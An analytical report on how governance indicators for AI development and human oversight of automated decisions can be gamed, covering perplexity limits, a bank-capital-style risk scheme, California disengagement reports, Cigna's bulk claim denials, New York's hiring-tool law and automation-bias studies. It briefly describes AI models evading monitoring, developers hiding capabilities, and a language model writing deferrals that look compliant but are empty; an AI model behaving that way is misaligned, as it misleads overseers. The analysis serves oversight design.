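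*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Better models have lower losses, so a developer that wanted to stay within a limit would try to make its loss look higher.

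Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute. It falls when better algorithms improve pretraining, even if the number of operations doesn't rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a similar argument from a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the later o3 scores 149, also with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o.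 GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit based on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

These are some of the few measurements in the debate. They show what the indicator misses, but not how developers would respond to a limit, because OpenAI built the models before anyone had proposed one.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily raise the loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. A developer could also do this less obviously. If a model's loss is 0.70 and the limit forbids anything below 0.75, the developer could make the model much worse at predicting one token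 in a hundred. Adding 10 to the loss on each of those tokens would raise the average to 0.80, and the model could still be just as good at everything else.

His third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A developer could make this shift without reporting anything false, much as British banks under the corset guaranteed bills instead of taking deposits. No perplexity limit has taken effect yet, so this remains a prediction.

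A simple limit on loss per token might put Anthropic, where Kaplan works, at a disadvantage to OpenAI. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage and each has a total loss of 91. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 182, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.50, so the second looks far more advanced. A developer could make its model look less advanced by using fewer, longer tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared set of test texts.

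Other cases are harder to judge. For example, a developer might start training models to predict several tokens at once, which could change the loss for legitimate reasons. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. They expect auditors to catch blatant gaming and still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They also worry that developers would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force and could use them all at once if it were lifted. Kaplan also wants to work on shared measures that would track loss together with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

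### A scheme modelled on bank capital

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early-warning scheme for models that developers use internally. A government coordinator would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures and send them to expert groups. Three metrics would determine how strict a model's safeguards must be, much as the riskiness of a bank's assets determines how much capital it must hold.

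- Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much harm a misaligned model could do. It equals C × A × R, where C is effective training compute, A is autonomy and R is reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry.
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts spend attacking the model to find faults, with more weight for independent testers and those with fuller access.
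- The Alignment Robustness Score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks.

Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent with C of 3 × 10²⁶, A of 0.70 and R of 0.15, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The scheme uses the upper values, and the score becomes 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the agent falls into it. (All the thresholds are illustrative.)

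Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but only 588 count after weighting, which is below the minimum of 1,000. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the minimum of 0.75. The developer must therefore stop the agent from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit takes place, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an outside evaluation.

Using the upper values is meant to discourage secrecy. In the example, though, full disclosure about autonomy alone wouldn't take the score out of the top tier. With A fixed at 0.70 and R still at 0.25, the score is 5.25 × 10²⁵. The developer would also have to narrow the estimate of reach.

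Mehta considers gaming of the metrics the scheme's most important structural weakness and borrows several defences from Basel. Any trained evaluator could use standard tables to set A and R, and the tables would also serve as a floor like the one under banks' own risk models. Developers would publish both their own score and the standard one, and outside auditors could check the inputs and penalise serious misreporting. Measuring over a trailing period would reduce the benefit of looking safe on a single date. A developer also couldn't gain by testing less, since a low hour count leads to stricter safeguards.

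The developer could still do more testing of little value. The agent is 412 weighted hours short of the minimum, and the internal team's hours count at 0.3, so about 1,370 more internal hours would be enough even if the team found nothing new. Mehta wants to discount duplicated work for this reason, but someone would have to judge which work was duplicated. Because the scales are relative, the agent's ECAR can also fall without any change to the agent. If a competitor deploys a system with twice the previous greatest reach, the agent's R halves and its ECAR falls to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, well below the top tier. Mehta would also tighten safeguards across the industry when capabilities advance quickly, which might offset some of this.

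Mehta concedes that the comparison with banking fails in several respects. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its shareholders' money, and its loan to another bank should appear in the other bank's accounts. AI capability has no equivalent for an auditor to check. Investors continuously reprice a bank's risk, but no market does this for an AI developer. Capabilities can also change within weeks, and no institution could rescue the system after a failure the way a central bank can by lending money.

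The scheme might give false assurance because its precise ratios rest on rough estimates. Mehta proposes treating the metrics as provisional and testing them in simulated emergencies before relying on them. Such exercises could show whether warnings reach the right people in time, but they would reveal much less about gaming, because a developer in an exercise has no product launch to protect.

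## Human oversight of automated decisions as it is recorded now

In several industries, human involvement in automated decisions already affects a firm's legal position or its reputation. Self-driving car companies in California have had to report how often test drivers take over. American health insurers need a doctor's review before they refuse some claims, and employers in New York City are exempt from a law on software used in hiring if people have enough influence over the outcome.

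### Test drivers who take the wheel

Since 2014 California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report each year how often a human had to step in. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a "disengagement" occurred when the technology failed, or when safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". The companies counted their own disengagements, and *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing data from autonomous vehicles, notes that the rule defined neither "immediate" nor "safe operation".

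A driver may take over because a fire engine is approaching, even though the car might have handled the situation. One company may report this as a disengagement, while another may decide afterwards that the driver was being cautious and leave it out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) confirms that some manufacturers did not report takeovers they considered unnecessary.

Apple used both readings in a single report. In a letter to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which AppleInsider describes, the company said that until June 2018 it had counted every driver takeover and every fault the software detected. From July it counted only "Important Disengagements", those that might have led to a safety problem or a breach of traffic rules.

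| Period | Miles driven autonomously | Events reported | Events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 3,112 |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 0.5 |

The rate fell by a factor of more than 6,000 over a summer, which is too much for improvements in the cars to explain, so nearly all of the fall must come from the new definition. But the rule was loose enough to allow the change, and Apple told the regulator about it. Apple's first method was also probably too broad, since it instructed drivers to take over in any situation the cars had not yet mastered.

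Companies cared about their disengagement rates even though no penalty depended on them. Waymo (2019) announced on its blog that its rate had halved to 0.09 per 1,000 miles, and said the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car does its job. A year later, according to Claims Journal (2020), Waymo said that the metric provided no relevant insight into its system's abilities and did not distinguish it from others. Kyle Vogt of Cruise, a rival, also called the reports inadequate for most purposes.

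Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, rightly object that companies choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so a disengagement rate reflects the roads as well as the car. A company that tests on empty highways will report fewer disengagements than one that tests in central San Francisco, even with identical software. A company could also lower its rate by asking its drivers to wait longer before grabbing the wheel, which would make testing more dangerous. None of these sources documents a company doing so.

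California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists what its mileage count excludes, including simulation, commercial service under a deployment permit, and systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale, which a human must supervise constantly. Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, according to Aaj TV's *Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits* (2026). Its "robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area used human drivers with driver-assistance software, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*. Staying outside the autonomous category had drawbacks for Tesla, which told customers that the software was not fully autonomous and still lacked the permits it would need to run without drivers. The case is better evidence of how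 much the count excludes than of gaming.

California has since abandoned disengagement reports. The rules it adopted in April 2026 require data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department says the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. After more than a decade, it still describes the old rule as requiring companies to count any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the rule's own wording.

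Under the new rules, a takeover counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies asked for this change, but they must still judge what caused each takeover. Hard braking requires less judgement, because a company can check it against the car's speed log without determining the driver's reasons. Under the department's proposal, an event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

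### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

Many American states require a doctor employed by a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published an investigation of how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, met this requirement. The investigation drew on internal records and interviews with former staff.

Cigna kept a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and the company's doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

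Cigna gave its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared, one of which showed that a single doctor had rejected 121,000 claims in two months. No regulator collected these figures. An outsider who saw only the denial letters would have learned only that a doctor had signed each one.

Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, confirmed that neither doctors nor nurses reviewed these cases, and said reviewing each by hand would be an "administrative hassle". He argued that the system let Cigna cheaply refuse claims it was entitled to refuse. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Paying a doctor to read each file could have used up much of that saving.

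Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It also rejected the description of doctors denying claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance schemes, automatically block wrongly coded claims, so one could argue that a doctor needn't review every mismatch between a code and a list. But those schemes do not automatically reject payment on medical grounds, and Cigna's letters told patients that their tests were not medically necessary.

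Appeals were a poor check on the denials. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, or about 15,000 of the 300,000. It refused to cover a $350 blood test for one patient, a doctor called Nick van Terheyden. A second Cigna doctor rejected his first appeal, and he won seven months after the test, when an outside reviewer read his records. If most people with a good case pay the bill instead of appealing, few denials would be reversed even if many were wrong.

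Members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, while Cigna says that the technology verifies codes. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Maryland's insurance administration said that doctors who approved the software's output without scrutiny would find it hard to comply with state law.

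If the documents and former staff are right, this was nominal review, in which a human signs off to meet a formal requirement without really examining the case. The evidence is strong because the system's designer describes it that way. Whether it was unlawful remains unresolved. A former official who helped conceive the programme recalled thinking that it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

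### Hiring software in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, whether a firm has any duties depends on the amount of human involvement. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began in July 2023.

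New York City's AI hiring law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the city's three tests: a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. For example, if an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 35 and references 25, the tool is covered. Changing the weights to 34, 36 and 30 would take it outside the law, although the software would be the same and most of the same people would probably get the jobs.

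Employers apply the tests to themselves, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

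If the students found no audit, the employer hasn't necessarily broken the law. It may use no such tool, may have decided the law doesn't cover its tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the report somewhere the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many break the law, because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

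Other findings point more directly to selective reporting. An audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the impact ratio is 0.8. American authorities often look for discrimination when the ratio is lower than that. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, while people in the auditing industry said in interviews that many tools on the market fall below it. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

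The largest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, so an employer with a bad audit may prefer to risk the fine. Wright and colleagues say that their data fit this explanation but can't prove it, since employers with fair tools may also be the ones most willing to be audited. One firm stopped using its tools for jobs in New York but kept using them elsewhere. Whether this only relocated the tools' use or achieved the law's purpose depends on one's view of the tools.

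Weak enforcement explains some of the silence. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. This comparison doesn't cover employers that published no audit. Three quarters of the state's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right department.

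*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, reports that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it lacked resources. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violators that no one had complained about. Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, so few will complain. The department may be changing course. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a tougher commissioner with more staff and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The city's oversight of its own AI tools has a similar weakness, because it relies on agencies to report which ones they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

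### What counts as human involvement in law

The New York test depends on how much weight the software has in a decision, while European law puts more emphasis on what the human does. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the article by inventing a token human role, even though a literal reading of "solely" would exempt a decision that an employee approved with one click. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

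The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that trained staff had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges found that Uber had failed to show that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and ordered the company to explain the decisions to the drivers. Uber later incurred €584,000 in penalties for not complying fully.

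In parallel cases against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the Dutch courts found that software had deducted money from drivers' pay without human intervention. On appeal, Ola also had to explain its fraud scores and the earnings profiles it kept on drivers. The rulings matter for oversight indicators because the burden of proof fell on the company. Uber could say that people had reviewed the cases, but it lost because it couldn't show what their review had contributed. The judges did not find that Uber had set up the review as a sham.

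Human review may also come too late in the process. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely a person is to repay. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a refusal can still count as automated even if a bank employee signs it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to build them so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article sets no minimum review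 time or override rate. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, connects that phrase to evidence more closely than most guidance does. Under it, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The regulator has also suggested "mystery shopping", in which a firm feeds misleading data into the system to see whether the reviewer disagrees with the result.

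California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. As in New York, a tool falls outside the rules if there is enough human involvement, but California's conditions concern the reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such tools for important decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so nobody can yet say how they will document their reviewers' work.

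### What each indicator measures

Lawyers can ask whether a review was meaningful, but for a regulator that wants a number, the simplest measure is the share of decisions reviewed. This measures how many decisions reached a person, but not what the person did with them. Cigna's bulk denials would all count as reviewed because a doctor signed them.

Review time is more informative, but mostly when it is very short. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short is good evidence that the file wasn't read. A longer time is weaker evidence of review, since the file may be open while the reviewer does something else. Averages also hide how reviewers divide their time between cases. A reviewer who spends one second on each of 90 cases and ten minutes on each of another ten averages 61 seconds per case, about the same as one who spends a minute on every case. The first approach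 could even be better if the ten were the hard cases.

The override rate, the share of machine recommendations that reviewers change or reject, is harder to interpret. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

A firm can observe the left side of the formula but usually none of the three quantities on the right, because it doesn't know which recommendations were wrong. The table applies the formula to three invented lenders, each with 10,000 decisions.

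| | Good software, careful reviewer | Poor software, inattentive reviewer | Good software, erratic reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (e) | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Errors caught (d) | 90% | 9% | 50% |
| Correct advice changed (f) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 20 | 919 | 545 |

The first two lenders report the same override rate, though one makes about 46 times as many mistakes as the other. The third has the highest override rate and looks the most vigilant, but its reviewer's overrides raised the number of errors from 100 to 545. A low rate can therefore mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped checking its recommendations, and a high rate can mean that the reviewer is correcting errors or introducing them.

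A seeded-error test can distinguish the first two lenders. The firm plants known mistakes among the real cases and counts how many the reviewers catch, which estimates d directly. With 100 planted errors, the careful reviewer would catch about 90 and the inattentive one about nine. If the planted mistakes resemble the real ones, the firm can then use d to estimate e. Airports similarly use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to keep screeners alert and record their performance.

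### Experiments on people who review machines

Experimenters know which recommendations are wrong, so unlike firms, they can measure how bad advice affects people's decisions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six medical cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice was sound. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the chatbot, so training and authority, two of the things the legal tests require, did not prevent the harm.

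Experienced reviewers are better at catching wrong automated suggestions, but they still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent.

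Hiring shows the same dependence. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people chose among job applicants with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. A New York employer could therefore accurately describe its software as one input among several even if the software's recommendations effectively determine whom it hires.

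Better software can make human reviewers less careful and less accurate. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed applications with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time, followed its advice more automatically and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. In this experiment, shorter review times did go with weaker checking. The result also makes a low override rate less reassuring, because people who use software that rarely needs overriding learn to stop looking for the exceptions.

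How a firm designs the review task also affects the override rate. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check. Some participants had to correct each error they flagged, while others only had to flag it. The extra work made people less engaged and more willing to accept wrong suggestions. Paying them for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A firm that requires a written reason for every override but none for agreement would probably lower its override rate in the same way, whether or not it meant to.

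Seeded-error tests can mislead because real errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. A test that plants errors in half of the cases, as the trial with the Pakistani doctors did, may therefore make reviewers look more alert than they are at work. Planting an error in only one case in a hundred is more realistic but slow, because a reviewer has to process 10,000 cases to meet 100 planted errors.

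All of these participants knew they were in a study, and most had no career or client at stake. The experiments show that people who appear attentive often miss machine errors. They don't measure how often this happens at any particular insurer or bank.

### Overload and intent

Reviewers who approve nearly everything may be lazy, short of time, or doing the job as their employer designed it, and their override rates can look the same in each case. According to an article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before an expensive treatment. That is 120 decisions in an eight-hour day. Debby Day, a former medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do the cases properly in that time. Those doctors wanted to examine the files but lacked the time, whereas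 the procedure for bulk denials gave them no file to examine.

Proving gaming would require evidence that a firm changed its record of human involvement to look better without changing the involvement itself. Lehman's internal documents proved this kind of gaming for its balance sheet, but no evidence as clear exists for oversight. The figures in Apple's revised count come close, but the company disclosed them. The withheld audits in New York suggest concealment, though the evidence is second-hand. Former Cigna executives describe the company's motive as saving money on claims, with the doctor's signature a legal formality.

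An employer or inspector could test for overload by repeating a seeded-error test on the same reviewers with fewer cases a day. If a reviewer catches 30 of 100 planted errors at 120 cases a day and 70 at 40 cases a day, most of the problem was lack of time. If the number stays at 30, the reviewer may lack the training to recognise the errors, the authority to act on them, or a reason to care.

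## How firms would manage oversight indicators with consequences attached

Any account of how firms would respond to a threshold on human oversight is a forecast. Evidence from other thresholds is a better guide to which methods firms would use than to how many firms would use them.

### Many measures, few thresholds

Most current proposals for measuring human influence concern companies that develop AI, where software does a growing share of the research behind the next model. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how many defects slip past review, and which actions AI systems may take without approval. Several help track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. None of the 14 has a threshold. Chan and colleagues warn that "review"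 may mean a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another, and that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

For now, a high figure for AI's share of research can be good publicity. In September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the headline figure from measures the company had just released. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. AI "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. If a law capped the share that AI leads at 30 per cent, a researcher could split one broad request into five narrow ones, and the same work might no longer count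 as AI-led. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down, and outsiders would then need to know whether the work had changed or only how it was classified.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold on its published metrics. Other proposals include thresholds on different things. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) defines two for autonomous AI research, with measurable indicators for each. IFP, an American think tank, wants thresholds on the riskiest automated research but leaves their values to later analysis. A developer that exceeded one would have an incentive to move staff and computing power into safety work or commercial uses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls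 for legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. He proposes 60 to 90 days for the law. A company could comply with either wait without anyone checking the model's work.

The closest proposal to an oversight threshold is Bodkin and colleagues' "comprehension audits", which no developer has tried yet. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to halt every release that depends on the work until they could. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its right to release anything.

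Measures for society as a whole are even less developed. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect confidential reports and combine them into industry-wide totals, again without a threshold. Outside AI development, the laws on hiring, credit and insurance set no minimum share of decisions that people must review.

### Three ways to reach 80 per cent

Suppose software at Marlow Credit makes 100,000 lending decisions a month. Marlow has 50 reviewers who each work 150 hours a month, for a total of 7,500 hours. A review takes 15 minutes, so they review 30,000 decisions a month, or 30 per cent. The regulator then announces that any lender reviewing less than 80 per cent of its "consequential decisions" must switch off its software.

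Marlow can hire 84 more reviewers. Reviewing 80,000 decisions for 15 minutes each takes 20,000 hours, which requires 134 reviewers, and it has 50. It can instead keep its current staff and cut the average review to about 5.6 minutes. Or it can keep staffing and review time the same and define "consequential decisions" so narrowly that only 37,500 count, perhaps by leaving out small loans. If its reviewers then work only on those decisions, they cover 80 per cent of them.

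The table assumes that 2 per cent of the software's decisions are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors in 15 minutes but only 30 per cent in 5.6 minutes.

| | Reviews a month | Minutes per review | Decisions that count | Published share | Errors caught, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 30,000 | 15 | 100,000 | 30% | 360 |
| Hire 84 reviewers | 80,400 | 15 | 100,000 | 80% | 965 |
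| Shorten reviews | 80,000 | 5.6 | 100,000 | 80% | 480 |
| Narrow the definition | 30,000 | 15 | 37,500 | 80% | 360 |

Marlow's shorter reviews aren't purely gaming, because it catches 120 more errors a month than before the rule. They would catch more errors in total than the old reviews as long as they caught more than 22.5 per cent of the errors in the decisions they covered. Even the narrow definition could help if mistakes do most harm in the 37,500 decisions that still count under it. The published share would be 80 per cent in every case.

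Hiring 84 reviewers at £60,000 a year each would cost Marlow about £5 million a year. The other two routes cost almost nothing, so in the reporting-cost model described earlier Marlow would turn to them first, and would probably combine them. If it excluded a quarter of its decisions, it would have 60,000 left to review and 7.5 minutes for each. A supervisor might find either the exclusion or the review time reasonable.

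### Share of decisions reviewed

A firm can raise its review share with little extra work by counting lighter checks as reviews or by leaving some decisions out of the total. Both have precedents. Cigna's doctors signed denials after an average of 1.2 seconds, and most of the New York employers that answered researchers' letters said the city's law on hiring software didn't apply to them.

Reviewers can also pay less attention when there is no threshold and no definition has changed. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in open-source AI projects between early 2024 and mid-2026, excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk. Among changes with no detectable use of AI, the share that a second person reviewed stayed at about 80 per cent, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46 per cent of their early level. For changes written with AI, comments fell to 36 per cent.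 A regulator who tracked only the share reviewed would have missed this decline. Over the same period, regular contributors' output rose by a median of 183 per cent. Reviewers were probably spreading their attention more thinly, though cleaner code would also attract fewer comments.

The regulator can block the narrow definition by taking the total from a source that the firm can't redefine, such as the number of offers and refusals Marlow sends to customers. To detect empty reviews, someone outside Marlow has to re-examine a random sample of the files.

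A regulator might instead require the software to refer difficult cases to a person, but a referral, like a signature, can be a mere formality. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) describes a test in which a language model was given a written policy and 300 invented banking cases. Of the model's deferrals for further review, 27 per cent looked compliant but contained nothing that would help a reviewer decide, although this figure is imprecise because the model deferred few cases. When fixed rules outside the model handled the clear-cut cases, the rate fell to 7 per cent. But those rules produce standard texts designed to score full marks, and about 41 per cent of the deferrals that the model still wrote itself were empty. A bank could therefore improve its score by writing better templates.

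### Override rate

A regulator worried about rubber-stamping might require reviewers to change at least 2 per cent of the software's recommendations. Marlow would then need 1,600 overrides on 80,000 reviews. Its reviewers could reach that number by making trivial changes, such as lowering a credit limit from £5,000 to £4,990. Marlow could even program the software to make obvious mistakes for them to correct.

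Neither trick is on record, but Apple changed a similar rate enormously by redefining which driver takeovers it counted. If the regulator instead set a maximum override rate to keep unreliable software off the market, Marlow could discourage overrides by requiring a two-page justification for each.

The regulator can count only overrides that significantly change what the customer receives. It can also give a second reviewer a random mix of overridden and accepted cases with the software's advice removed. If that reviewer agrees with the software as often as with the overrides, the overrides aren't correcting much.

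### Review time

Under a ten-minute minimum, a reviewer can decide a case in two minutes and leave the file open for eight more. Marlow could make this automatic by disabling the "approve" button until the time is up. Review times would then cluster just above ten minutes, much as French employers' declared headcounts cluster at 49. The clustering would show that the rule had changed behaviour, but some reviewers might be using the extra minutes well.

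Comparing reported review time with paid hours gives a better check. If Marlow reports 80,000 reviews of ten minutes each, that is 13,333 hours of work, but it pays its 50 reviewers for only 7,500. For the report to be true, each reviewer would have had to work on nearly two files at once, on average. Marlow could make the totals agree by reporting more paid hours, but payroll and tax records would expose the false figure.

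A minimum review time can also do harm when everyone follows it, because a reviewer who must spend ten minutes on an obvious approval has less time for an application that needs forty.

### Staffing

Suppose the regulator requires one reviewer for every 1,000 decisions a month, which means 100 at Marlow. Marlow could comply most cheaply by giving 50 people in customer service the title of reviewer and one file each a week. French employers understated their headcounts when the authorities seldom checked, and British departments reclassified administration costs, so firms seem likely to relabel staff as reviewers.

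Marlow's log-in records could expose this, as payroll records exposed the false headcounts in France. If half of the reviewers handled 99 per cent of the files, the other half are counted as reviewers but do almost no reviewing.

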